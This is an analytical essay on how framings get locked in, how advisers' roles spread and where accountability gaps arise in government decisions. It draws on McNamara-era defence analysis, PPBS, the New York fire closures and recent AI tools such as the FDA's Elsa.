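Suppose an education ministry judges schools by exam results, and this measure helps it make decisions worth £10 million a year to the public. A better measure would raise that to £12 million. Whenever the ministry considers switching, it expects to need a measure for ten more years, so the better one would add £20 million in total. But each year of use adds £5 million to the cost of switching, because there are more records to convert and staff to retrain. If the ministry hears of the better measure in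 year two, switching costs £10 million and is worth doing. If it hears in year six, switching costs £30 million, and it should keep the worse measure. People who keep a locked-in framing may therefore be acting sensibly.

A framing is locked in if it stays in use even though people starting afresh would choose something else. Some methods last because they are good, such as double-entry bookkeeping. It is more than five hundred years old and would be very expensive to replace, but new companies with no old records to convert also choose it. Lock-in is separate from dependence on a supplier. A ministry could move its exam data to another software company and still judge schools by exams, or keep the company and change the measure.

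### How a framing takes hold

Officials can only compare what somebody has recorded, and people usually record things in the categories that the last budget or report used. In an interview with WGBH, Enthoven said that American strategy in the 1950s assumed an overwhelming Soviet superiority on land. The charts behind this assumption counted divisions, of which the Soviet Union supposedly had about 175 and the United States 16. But the Soviet army had only about two million soldiers to America's one million, or about 11,000 for each Soviet division and 62,000 for each American one. The charts counted all divisions as equal.

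Enthoven's office pressed for counts of soldiers, guns and tanks instead, and found that the two alliances had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe. He was praising his own office, and troop numbers are only part of an army's strength, but anyone with the two totals could have divided one by the other. He thought the old separation of military planning from budgeting had discouraged this calculation.

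Staff are another source of lock-in. If an office adopts a new measure, people who have spent their careers learning to calculate the old one lose some of the benefit of that work, and they are also the people the minister will ask whether the change is wise. Schlesinger observed that offices recruit people who agree with them. This recruitment makes the lock-in worse, because current staff select the next generation for agreement with their own views.

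Opponents can strengthen a framing by arguing well within it. McNamara's analysts gave little weight to a general who said that a bomber was worth having for reasons their study did not count, but they had to answer one who showed that they had underestimated the number of targets it would destroy. The services therefore built up their own analysis staffs. These staffs could catch errors in a calculation, but each time a service won an argument about the number of targets destroyed, it helped to confirm that this was the right measure.

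A framing can also produce its own evidence. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and each police officer on patrol detects five a month. If the police send six officers to the first district and four to the second, they record 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second. The first district now appears to have 50% more drug crime, so the police keep six officers there and record the same figures the next month.

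### Assured destruction and the size of the missile force

In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, McNamara said that in a nuclear war the United States should attack the enemy's forces and try to spare its cities. According to his adviser William Kaufmann, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Such a request has no natural limit, since the enemy can always build more targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) quotes Kaufmann's recollection that McNamara kept asking what the ceiling was.

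His staff found one by changing the question to how many weapons the United States would need to survive a surprise Soviet attack and then destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. They called this ability "assured destruction". The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven and Smith's *How Much Is Enough?* describes the percentages as a judgement by McNamara that the president and Congress accepted. The book's table shows the damage different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union. The last column below is calculated from that table.

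| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per additional 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 37 million |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 15 million |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 11 million |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 5.5 million |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 3.3 million |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 1.8 million |

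The first warheads would hit the largest cities, leaving fewer people and factories for later ones to destroy. Industrial damage hardly rises after 200 warheads. Meeting the population target would take roughly 200 to 300 warheads, between the second and third rows. The industry target doesn't affect the requirement because fewer than 100 warheads would meet it. McNamara thus set the requirement near the point where more warheads added little damage for their cost.

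Stopping at 200 warheads makes sense if the goal is to damage cities, but the table doesn't show what would deter the Soviet leaders. Two hundred was far too many if they would have given up any war that cost them Moscow, and too few if they would have accepted the loss of a quarter of their people to win Europe. The point at which extra warheads add little also depends on what is counted. An analyst who counted destroyed missile silos would have found extra warheads useful well beyond 200.

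The standard was also flexible. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), McNamara's first version required killing 25 to 30 per cent of the population and destroying two-thirds of industry. His staff planned for bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons, in case the other two failed. If all three had worked, they would have delivered six times what the 200-warhead row requires. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large, not because he could show that it was strategically necessary.

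Kaufmann called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force" and a "white lie". The magazine that printed the remarks belongs to an association that supports the Air Force and never liked the doctrine, but Kaufmann had worked for the other side and had no obvious reason to belittle his own work.

### From yardstick to strategy

McNamara used the percentages in his annual statements to Congress. People who had never seen the argument with the Air Force read them there as an account of how the country would deter war. In January 1968 he wrote that deterrence was the "cornerstone" of strategic policy and that assured destruction must have first call on resources. Four years later *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a critical study for the Pentagon, described the belief in assured destruction itself as the cornerstone.

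By then the yardstick had acquired supporters who cared little about the price of Minuteman missiles. According to Boylan and colleagues, they argued that if each superpower could destroy the other, further weapons were a waste of money, and neither side had to rush to match what the other might build in future. Rough equality would be safe, they thought, which made arms control treaties possible. They considered missile defences for cities dangerous because these might provoke the other side into building more missiles. People could reasonably have adopted the framing in 1970 because of these arguments, even if switching to another framing had been easy.

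The opponents worked largely with the same quantities. Donald Brennan, one of the study's three authors, had added the word "mutual" in 1969 to ridicule the doctrine with the acronym MAD, which made it famous. Harold Brown, who had just stepped down as Air Force secretary, argued that year that the losses a Soviet leader would accept depended on what he stood to gain. But Brown's own test of deterrence included the ratio of surviving population and industry on the two sides, so an analyst could have applied much of it by calculating one more ratio from the existing tables.

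Boylan and colleagues thought the doctrine's great weakness was its assumption that Soviet leaders reasoned in the same way. They found no equivalent idea in Soviet military writing. When the United States announced a missile defence for its cities, which should have alarmed a government that relied on assured destruction, the Soviet Union did not criticise the plan. It began to make hostile comments after the Americans switched to defending missile silos, which was harmless according to the theory. This evidence is thin, since governments do not always say what worries them, and Boylan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the criticism was aimed at the arms industry. But it was a reason to doubt the framing, and American policy was slow to change in response.

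### What the war plans contained

The military had never organised its war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), around the yardstick of assured destruction. A Joint Staff review of June 1964, published by the National Security Archive (2018), describes guidance that gave priority to Soviet bombers, missiles and other nuclear forces. Cities and industry came second, and only one of the five attack options included them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, McNamara left the existing plan unchanged, so assured destruction never became the strategy for fighting a war.

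General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, went further and said that "we never targeted cities". That is hard to reconcile with the 1964 review, in which the option against cities aimed to destroy 70 per cent of Soviet industrial floor space. Perhaps he meant that planners did not aim at people as such. But the Joint Staff considered using "population loss as the primary yardstick" for destroying an enemy society. The Archive's researchers see McNamara's influence in this language, though they do not know whether planners ever adopted the measure.

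The staff then tried to apply it to China. Killing 30 per cent of all Chinese, or 212 million people, would have taken an "exorbitant" number of weapons, because 84 per cent of the population lived in the countryside. They proposed instead to destroy 30 cities and half of industry and to kill 30 per cent of the urban population. If that means 30 per cent of everyone in towns, it comes to about 34 million people, less than a fifth of the original figure. The staff nevertheless concluded that China would then "no longer be a viable nation".

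The war plan also had a locked-in measure, the probability of severely damaging each target. Planners wanted 90 per cent for most targets and 95 per cent for the most urgent. If one warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, two have a 91 per cent chance and three have 97, so meeting the higher standard can take three warheads instead of two. Each Soviet installation that intelligence officers discovered added to the number required. In 1969 the smallest option in the plan used about 1,750 weapons, although a few hundred were enough for assured destruction.

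President Nixon saw a briefing on this plan within days of taking office and, according to one of his staff, was "appalled". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, asked for smaller options. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* describes how little he got. The Joint Chiefs replied that the tasks in the plan supported one another. If the president used a few missiles on their own, the Soviet reply might destroy forces that the rest of the plan needed. This was a real military objection, but it also shows lock-in, because nobody could alter one part of the plan without redoing the others. Civilian analysts and CIA officials doubted for other reasons that a small nuclear war would stay limited.

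Several things then made change easier or more urgent. The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. An arms control agreement was about to limit those defences severely, so planners would have to find new targets for thousands of warheads anyway. Better computers let them prepare more options. The Soviet Union had also built up its own missiles. James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, told Congress in March 1974 that the United States needed choices "other than suicide or surrender", according to *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006).

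Nixon had signed a directive ordering limited options that January. President Carter's Directive 59 of July 1980 refined the approach, calling for attacks on what Soviet leaders were thought to value most, including their armed forces and their control of the country. Assured destruction remained as a last resort. The war plan was slower to change than the doctrine. Nuclear planners questioned whether civilians should be involved at all, and by mid-1975 Kissinger was complaining that after years of requests for a new plan "they can't do it". The version finished in early 1976 still consisted mainly of very large attacks. Assured destruction had been the official public doctrine for about ten years, and it lasted partly on merit. The war plan is the better example of lock-in, since it had changed very little seven years after a president and his closest adviser began seeking a new one.

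### RYAN and the signs of war

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered them and Soviet military intelligence to watch for signs of these preparations. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Officers abroad received lists of things to report. In London they were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings late in the evening, track the movements of important officials, and look for unusual activity among church leaders and bankers. They were also to check the price paid to blood donors, in case the government was building up stocks, but nobody in Moscow seems to have known that British donors were unpaid.

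Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow, alarmed, asked for more. Even in peacetime, an officer who watches 20 signs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of looking abnormal in a given month, will see at least one abnormal sign in 88 per cent of months. An office that reports only abnormal signs will therefore send Moscow a worrying message nearly every month.

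The KGB also had a computer model, built in the 1970s, that compared Soviet and American power. It used about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data, weighted partly by what Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model fixed American power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a surprise attack at 60 and comfortable at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. Because the American figure was fixed, a weaker Soviet economy could lower the score and make an attack look more likely even if the Americans had done nothing.

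In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. American intelligence agencies concluded the following year that Soviet leaders had not seriously expected a war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, reviewed the evidence in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, and criticised the agencies for being too confident. The board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviet side, though it found it hard to tell how much. It thought the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to.

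RYAN's officers collected almost nothing that could have shown their instructions to be wrong, because they had little reason to report a ministry with its lights off or an empty car park. The argument that RYAN confirmed its own assumptions therefore does not depend on how frightened the Politburo was. Historians still disagree about that, and some think the danger has been greatly exaggerated.

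### Many offices, the same few models

Language models could lock in a framing without anyone ordering it. Suppose a transport ministry asks a chatbot why fewer people take the bus, and it lists fares, reliability, car ownership and working from home. Local councils ask the same question and get much the same list. The ministry notices that the answers agree and prints the four causes on a consultation form. A woman who stopped taking the bus because the stop frightened her at night ticks "reliability" because it is the closest option. The next year, another model summarises the replies and reports that the four causes cover nearly all of them. By then each cause has its own budget line, although nobody has tested the list.

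AlgorithmWatch warns about the early part of this story, in which officials seem to agree because their chatbots gave similar answers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry more about the later part. Developers already know that models get worse if trained repeatedly on text that models wrote, and they can filter such text out or keep older data. But these measures don't help if people wrote the new text themselves after a model had shaped what they thought, as the woman did with her form.

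There is fairly good evidence that different models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In most of the answers time was a river, and in most of the rest it was a weaver. A department that consults models from several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Users' ideas converge as well. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) compared ideas from people who had used ChatGPT with ideas from people who had not. In one task, inventing a toy from a brick and a fan, 94 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT overlapped with somebody else's, and several people gave their toy the same name. The best evidence that judgements converge is still Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a chatbot drew opposing views together.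 Some of that convergence was learning, and a government would want its departments to agree on a correct answer.

None of these experiments involved civil servants in different departments working on the same policy, and none tracked how a document written with a model affected the following year's advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say this full feedback loop has not been studied. The obvious way to start would be to examine the prompts officials write, but governments mostly refuse to release them. Convergence is also not yet lock-in, because companies replace their models every few months, and officials might get a fifth cause for the empty buses from a new model or by asking for one. Whether anyone acts on it probably depends more on the form and the budget lines than on the model.

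### Dependence on suppliers

Ten of the eleven AI tools at Britain's Cabinet Office rely on American models, according to Computer Weekly. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) complains that British departments increasingly use AI through a single foreign company's platform, on terms the company can change without British consent. In July 2026 a committee of MPs warned that the country might not be able to count on its allies for important technology. The committee's evidence included American restrictions on access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

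The United States government has found one of its AI suppliers hard to remove. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, describe how the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, then softened the ban. Claude also ran inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that agencies already used. Programmers had written other software with its help, which nobody can reliably identify afterwards.

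Changing tools can be quick when another is available. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its own officials, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. Redbox had also run on models from American companies, so the switch did little to make the government less dependent on them. It also did not require officials to reconsider the questions they had been asking. Redbox could present its findings as a Cabinet note, and an official who had settled on useful headings could immediately paste them into Copilot.

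## Scope creep: how an adviser's role spreads

Scope creep happens when an adviser's role spreads to questions or powers it wasn't set up and tested for. Suppose a transport department buys a program to predict how fast road surfaces wear out. If officials later use it on railway track, its role has spread to a new subject. If officials used to name a road and ask about it, but the program now draws up the list of roads to consider, its role has spread to an earlier stage of the decision. If it can also book the repair crews, its role has spread from advice to action.

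An adviser who does well on one subject is usually asked about others, because officials elsewhere can see the success more easily than the conditions that made it possible. Spare capacity also makes new uses cheap. If a department already owns a program that advises on roads, using it for railways might cost only £10,000, while a proper trial on railways would cost £150,000. A manager with £20,000 could pay for the new use but not for a trial to check that it works.

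An adviser gets to choose the questions when the people in charge don't know what to ask, or when nobody else suggests questions to them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, described how this happened to economists in government. They used to receive a fixed objective and look for the cheapest way to meet it. But whether an objective is worth pursuing depends partly on its cost, so they began to adjust the objective to the money available. Each step is reasonable, since someone who finds that a bridge will cost ten times the expected sum ought to ask whether a ferry would do. Enthoven said openly that his office did design as well as analysis, because it invented alternatives for McNamara to consider.

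Advisory systems often start to move from advising to acting when human approval looks like a waste of time. Suppose an official spends ten minutes checking each of 1,000 grants that software recommends, about 167 hours, and approves 980. Her manager sees that the checks almost never change anything and proposes to drop them. But if each of the other 20 grants would have wasted £5,000, her checks saved £100,000, or about £600 an hour. Companies that sell AI systems also have commercial reasons to offer tools that act. McNamara's analysts moved partly from advising to acting without any software, when new weapons came to need their clearance before development.

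### Weapons analysts on airliners, oil and ships

Most of the extra work in Enthoven's office came through McNamara. The president made McNamara chairman of a cabinet committee on the supersonic transport, a proposed American airliner. McNamara also led a committee on oil imports and belonged to a group on merchant shipping. Each time, he turned to his own economists. Enthoven could not recall anyone ever formally appointing him to such a body.

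When somebody at a meeting objected that a subject was none of the Defense Department's business, McNamara answered that he was a cabinet officer of the United States, with responsibilities to the government as a whole. Enthoven admired this answer, which is a good argument against narrow departmental thinking but sets no limit on what a defence secretary's analysts may study.

Enthoven's group found that the airliner could cover its costs only under fairly optimistic assumptions. The government kept funding it anyway, until Congress cut off the money in 1971. The analysts had expanded into a new subject but had little visible influence over it.

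The oil study concerned residual oil, a heavy fuel that power stations in the north-east burned. Coal producers and railways wanted tighter limits on imports, so that the power stations would buy more coal and mines in Appalachia would hire more people. The analysts compared the cost to electricity users with the number of jobs the limits would create. If a quota added $60 million a year to electricity bills and created 5,000 jobs, each job would cost $12,000 a year. Enthoven thought this was the lowest figure anyone could defend, and the true cost was probably many times higher. A typical American family then lived on about $7,000 a year. The study showed that a quota was a very expensive way to help Appalachia, but it did not settle whether the region deserved help.

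The analysts also expected nuclear power to supply much of the growth in electricity and cap the price of coal and oil, so the problem would largely solve itself. The government did not act on the proposal, and Enthoven called the result "sort of a non-study". The nuclear forecast was too optimistic, since reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and coal remained the country's largest source of electricity until 2016. Many energy specialists had made the same mistake.

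Enthoven's economists had already studied merchant shipping in depth, because the number of transport aircraft and supply ships the Pentagon had to own depended on how many merchant ships it could call on in a war. They turned this work into memoranda, which McNamara used to advise the president.

Enthoven welcomed the extra work of the oil study as a relief from "the grindstone of weapons and defense", and in 1968 he also wanted analysis to spread to military operations, where it had been little used until then.

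### PPBS leaves the Pentagon

President Johnson took the largest step on 25 August 1965, when he told his cabinet that the whole government would adopt the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system. He said in *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (Johnson, 1965) that the purpose was to bring every American "the full promise of a finer life" at the least possible cost. The same day, a White House memorandum (1965) told agency heads to begin developing plans at once, although detailed instructions were still weeks away. In October the Budget Bureau, which prepared the president's budget, sent a directive to 22 agencies and urged 17 more to consider the system seriously. By May 1966 departments were using the system for their rough spending plans.

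The civilian agencies had had nine months. Enthoven pointed out that the Pentagon had started with at least ten years of RAND research, and that each civilian field would need its own. He thought the system could work in fields such as transport, housing and health, but not just because the president ordered it. If the armed services had believed the system was Hitch's idea and not McNamara's, he said, they would have gone round the analysts to McNamara. He therefore took Johnson's order as "a goal and a hope".

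Agencies were supposed to follow the Pentagon and base each year's budget on a five-year plan. *Looking Back at PPBS* (Havens, 1977) explains why this failed. Harry Havens had spent ten years in the budget office before he joined the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. In his account, planning and budgeting never really connected. The analysts often left out the existing budget staff, hinting that they should stick to routine accounting, and so lost the help of the people who best understood how agencies got their money.

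Johnson could see that things were moving slowly. In his November 1966 *Memorandum on the Operation of the Government-Wide Planning, Programing, and Budgeting Systems*, he ordered the budget director to report to him on progress every quarter. A paper that Congress's Joint Economic Committee published in 1969 stated that no such report was known to have been submitted.

In June 1971 President Nixon's budget office told agencies that they no longer had to send in the plans and studies. Havens thought people made too much of this. Budget officials had learned that asking for costs, benefits and effects in later years was useful, and they kept doing it as part of their normal work. A 1974 law then required Congress to have five-year projections. Havens was defending an effort he had been part of, but he had seen its failures as well as its successes.

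The analysts trained to carry out the procedure also remained after it was cancelled. According to Edward Banfield (1980), in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, the Civil Service Commission already listed 563 senior civil servants associated with programme analysis in 1970. Banfield, a political scientist hostile to the trend, expected graduates in policy analysis to dominate the upper levels of the career service within a decade or two.

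### Why defence was a special case

Schlesinger had predicted much of the trouble in June 1967, when the civilian system was in its second year. He called the Defense Department "an abnormally easy place" for this kind of analysis, mainly because the secretary could impose the results. A 1958 law had given him enough authority over the services to do so. The armed forces supplied nothing that large groups of voters used every day, so few voters would defend a particular bomber, although towns that depended on bases would resist closures. Schlesinger knew that his argument contradicted President Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex, and he invited sceptics to look at what McNamara had done to the Strategic Air Command.

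A civilian secretary had only weak control over subordinates, who had their own allies in Congress. The choices also crossed departmental boundaries. In natural resources alone, Schlesinger listed six federal agencies with separate missions, including one that built dams and another that managed forests. An analyst inside any of them could recommend a better way to do its existing job, but moving money between agencies offered larger gains.

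Many agencies also confused what they produced with what the public needed. The Forest Service measured its success in timber, but Schlesinger thought a little research on how sawmills cut wood might well be worth more than a lot of new trees. He expected agencies to learn the vocabulary of systems analysis well before they adopted its way of thinking, so that "the same old programs will be presented in new costumes".

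Politics was often a bigger obstacle than ignorance. Schlesinger told the story of a farmer who turned down a method for raising his output because he already knew how to farm twice as well as he did. Governments knew of plenty of obsolete programmes without any analysis, but kept them because somebody would object if they closed. A president who wanted votes also had reason to announce a programme while it was still cheap and leave the full cost for later, which systems analysts advise against.

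Schlesinger probably underrated Congress, whose members fought McNamara hard over nuclear submarines. His argument explains why analysts could get their way in defence, but it doesn't show that they were right. An agency with powerful friends can expose bad studies as well as block good ones, so the conditions that made the Pentagon easy to reform also removed some of the people who might have caught mistakes.

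The Joint Economic Committee's papers of 1969 included assessments by Wildavsky, the budget scholar Allen Schick and Alice Rivlin, an economist who had run planning at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Wildavsky argued that defence was a bad model for civilian agencies, and that policy analysis would do better if the government stopped tying it to the budget. In his fullest assessment, a 1973 article on the end of the system, Schick blamed the government for hastily introducing it everywhere at once, and analysts for never getting into the routine work of putting a budget together. Rivlin was more hopeful about the analysis itself. In a 1971 book, she wrote that analysts had become good at describing social problems and at working out who would initially gain from a programme and who would pay for it. But they had made little progress in comparing the benefits of, say, a health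 programme and a school programme, and they knew little about how to make either more effective. If Rivlin was right, better procedures could not have saved the civilian system, because the knowledge it needed did not exist.

### New York's fire stations

RAND also looked for work outside defence. In 1968 it began advising New York City under Mayor John Lindsay, and the next year it and the city set up the New York City-RAND Institute. The fire department became the institute's best-known client. Alarms had been rising steeply for years, and the city could not afford enough new fire companies (crews with an engine or a ladder truck) to keep up.

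Edward Blum, Peter Kolesar and their colleagues at the institute found that the average distance from a fire to the nearest free fire company is roughly proportional to the square root of the area per free company. With four times as many free companies, that distance is about half as long.

In an invented example about closing stations, two districts have the same area, but the busy one has 16 companies and ten times as many serious fires as the other.

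| District | Average distance now | After closing one company | Serious fires a year | Extra miles travelled to all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, all 4 companies free | 1.00 miles | 1.15 miles | 200 | 31 |
| Busy, all 16 companies free | 0.50 miles | 0.52 miles | 2,000 | 33 |
| Busy, 10 of the 16 out on calls | 0.82 miles | 0.89 miles | 2,000 | 156 |

A planner who looks at average distance will close a company in the busy district, where the loss barely changes the average. If the planner counts every fire, closing a company in the busy district is about as harmful as closing one in the quiet district. If most of the busy district's companies are usually out on calls, closing one there does five times as much harm as closing one in the quiet district.

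In November 1972 New York City closed six fire companies and moved seven others. More closures followed as the city approached bankruptcy in 1975. Large parts of the South Bronx burned during that decade. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, in a 1998 book, and the journalist Joe Flood, in *The Fires* (2010), put much of the blame on RAND, arguing that its models steered cuts towards poor, crowded districts with many fires. The Wallaces objected that the calculations behind the closures made too little allowance for companies already out on calls. Flood added that the data on travel times were poor, and that officials spared some stations in politically influential neighbourhoods regardless of the models' results.

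The size of the harm is much harder to establish. Fires had been increasing before the first closures, while landlords were abandoning buildings and some were burning them for the insurance. The city was also running out of money, so it would probably have closed stations without RAND, perhaps in some of the same places. Blum and Kolesar's published rule did allow for busy companies. The critics have a stronger case against using travel time as the measure. It was easy to calculate but only a substitute for deaths and destroyed homes, and Bronx residents had far less chance to challenge it than the Air Force had when it disliked Paxson's bombers.

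### From summaries to agents at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, launched a language-model tool called Elsa on 2 June 2025 and said it would help employees with reading, writing and summarising. In the same announcement, the agency said it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority targets for inspection. That use amounts to recommending which factories to inspect first, and people could easily miss it in a list of office tasks.

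In July, CNN reported FDA employees' complaints that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make such errors, and the agency stressed that nobody had to use it. On 1 December 2025, the FDA announced that all its employees could use AI agents for tasks including premarket product reviews, inspections and scheduling meetings. It also invited employees to build their own agents and show them in January 2026.

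The announcements show that the software's role widened a great deal in six months, though they do not show that it approved a drug or ordered an inspection, and the FDA promised human oversight. The agency reported as a sign of success that more than 70 per cent of its staff had used Elsa. That is evidence that people found the tool convenient, perhaps for drafting emails, but very little evidence that it picks the right factories to inspect. Summaries can change a decision even where nobody widens the tool's role, as with the British tools that summarise asylum cases.

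### When a wider role is deserved

Advisers who do good work get more of it, and a government that refused to give them anything new would waste a lot of talent. Many skills also apply to new subjects. An economist who can estimate the lifetime cost of a bomber can do the same for an airliner, and if Enthoven's group had stayed away from the supersonic transport, the aircraft's promoters would have faced less scrutiny.

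The debate over missile defence is a good argument for letting advisers choose some of the questions. The Army's studies of a system to protect American cities used the official intelligence forecasts of Soviet forces. Those forecasts assumed that the United States would build no such system, so the Army was in effect testing its defence against an enemy that would not respond to it. Analysts who only checked the Army's arithmetic would have missed this problem. McNamara saw that it was important, and Enthoven's office pressed the Army to repeat the calculations with a Soviet response. Including the response greatly changed the results, while much of what the two sides had been arguing about hardly affected them.

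One way to tell a deserved expansion of an adviser's role from scope creep is to ask whether evidence about the new task alone would justify giving it to the adviser. Enthoven's economists pass this test for merchant shipping, which they had studied for years. PPBS mostly fails it in the civilian agencies, because its record was in defence and people in some of the new fields had barely formulated their problems. The New York case is mixed because RAND had studied the fire department for about four years before the 1972 closures, but much of its evidence was about how quickly fire engines arrived.

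For Elsa, the evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The FDA could inspect 200 factories that the tool picked and 200 that its inspectors picked in the usual way, without telling the inspection teams which were which. If the teams found serious faults in 80 of the first group and 48 of the second, the result would justify using the tool to help choose inspection targets, but not to help review drugs. No such trial exists for choosing which questions a government should ask, because nobody can score the questions that went unasked. The best available check in that case is probably a rival with its own list, as the Army and Enthoven's office were for each other.

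An adviser may also need to pass another test on its original subject. Enthoven told a Senate committee that big mistakes about the cost of new weapons had become much less likely because his office had improved its methods. Within a year, many weapons were costing far more than the office had projected.

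## Accountability gaps: who answers for a decision that advice shaped

When Enthoven's reassuring forecast about the cost of new weapons turned out wrong, senators at least knew whom to question. In 2007 the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability, roughly, as a duty to explain one's conduct to somebody who can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. An accountability gap exists when advice shaped a decision and nobody has to answer for that influence.

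Suppose a transport minister closes one of six coastguard stations. A consultant's model ranked the six, and an official turned the ranking into a two-page submission. A boat then sinks near the closed station, and a parliamentary committee asks why the minister chose that one. She can say it ranked last. But she did not work out the reasons for the ranking herself, so if a member asks whether the model counted summer visitors, she has to ask somebody else.

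The consultant knows about the summer visitors, but he did not close the station. He can truthfully tell the committee that the minister was free to keep it open.

The committee might turn to the file, which contains the final submission but not the earlier draft, where the official listed two other ways to save the money. It also has no note of the telephone call in which the consultant talked her out of them. Nobody can now tell how much the consultant's advice changed the decision. The committee can still blame the minister, since she signed, but that won't explain what went wrong, and the next model may leave out the summer visitors too.

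### Many hands and crumple zones

In a 1980 article, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the fact that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The customary answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole organisation. Thompson thought both let people off too easily, because resignations can become a ritual and blaming everybody means that nobody in particular has to change.

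Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they contributed and what they could have known. He would hold the consultant responsible for leaving out the visitors, the official for dropping the alternatives, and the minister for not asking what was missing from the model. That requires finding out who did what, so the missing draft matters much more to Thompson than to a committee content to blame the minister.

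Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a different failure in 2019, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures and so protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the plant sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when in fact it had stuck open. Many people blamed the operators, even though the panel was badly designed.

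Much of this problem predates AI. Few secretaries of defense could have followed a RAND computer model line by line. But Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, had to appear before hostile committees, and the office lost much of its role when Melvin Laird became secretary. A language model has no job to lose, so the consequences can fall only on the official who used it, the department that bought it and the company that made it. None of them chose the particular sentence that misled a minister. If asked to explain its answer, the model may give reasons that did not produce it.

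Software makes accountability easier in one respect. Nobody recorded everything Enthoven told McNamara in conversation, but a department can cheaply keep every question its officials type and every answer they get. If those records are missing, somebody usually decided not to keep or release them.

### Senator Jackson and the Pentagon's reasons

In 1967 Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, chaired hearings on PPBS and questioned Enthoven about how the Pentagon used analysis. Jackson already had reason to distrust the Pentagon's explanations. In November 1962, McNamara had awarded the contract for the TFX, a fighter for both the Air Force and the Navy, to General Dynamics, although the services' selection board preferred Boeing, a large employer in Jackson's state. The written justification ran to five pages, and government auditors who asked for the cost estimates behind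 McNamara's judgement found none on paper. The case shows that a decision can lack a proper record even when a minister overrules his advisers and makes it himself.

By 1967 Congress had far more to read. McNamara's long annual statements gave reasons for the size of each force, and Enthoven could explain the method behind them. Lofgren, who writes a blog about weapons acquisition, introduces the exchange between Jackson and Enthoven by complaining that the department over-analysed its programmes but still made shallow decisions. Another senator, Karl Mundt, said Congress "used to face" the question of how much to spend. Under programme budgeting, McNamara's office had compared the alternatives and assembled the packages before the budget reached Congress.

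Legislators could therefore learn what the department wanted, how it measured effectiveness and what reasons it gave, but they were much less likely to learn how the analysis had changed the outcome. The Draft Presidential Memorandums were confidential advice to the president, so Congress did not normally see which options the analysts had rejected or what McNamara had changed between drafts. The Joint Chiefs could testify, and when they disagreed with McNamara in public, members of Congress learned some of the arguments.

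Even a well-informed question may not uncover every reason for a decision. A senator who asked in 1967 why the country needed 1,000 Minuteman missiles would have heard about assured destruction. Bundy later explained that McNamara expected Congress to find the number acceptably large. If Bundy was right, the senators' own likely reaction was one of the reasons for the number, and they would not have found that reason in any study.

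A reasonable argument for keeping such papers confidential is that advisers who expect to read their drafts in a newspaper write more cautiously, so a president may hear fewer doubts. But Congress has to judge a decision while it can still act on it. Historians can now read many of the memorandums, long after McNamara left office.

### AI summaries in British asylum cases

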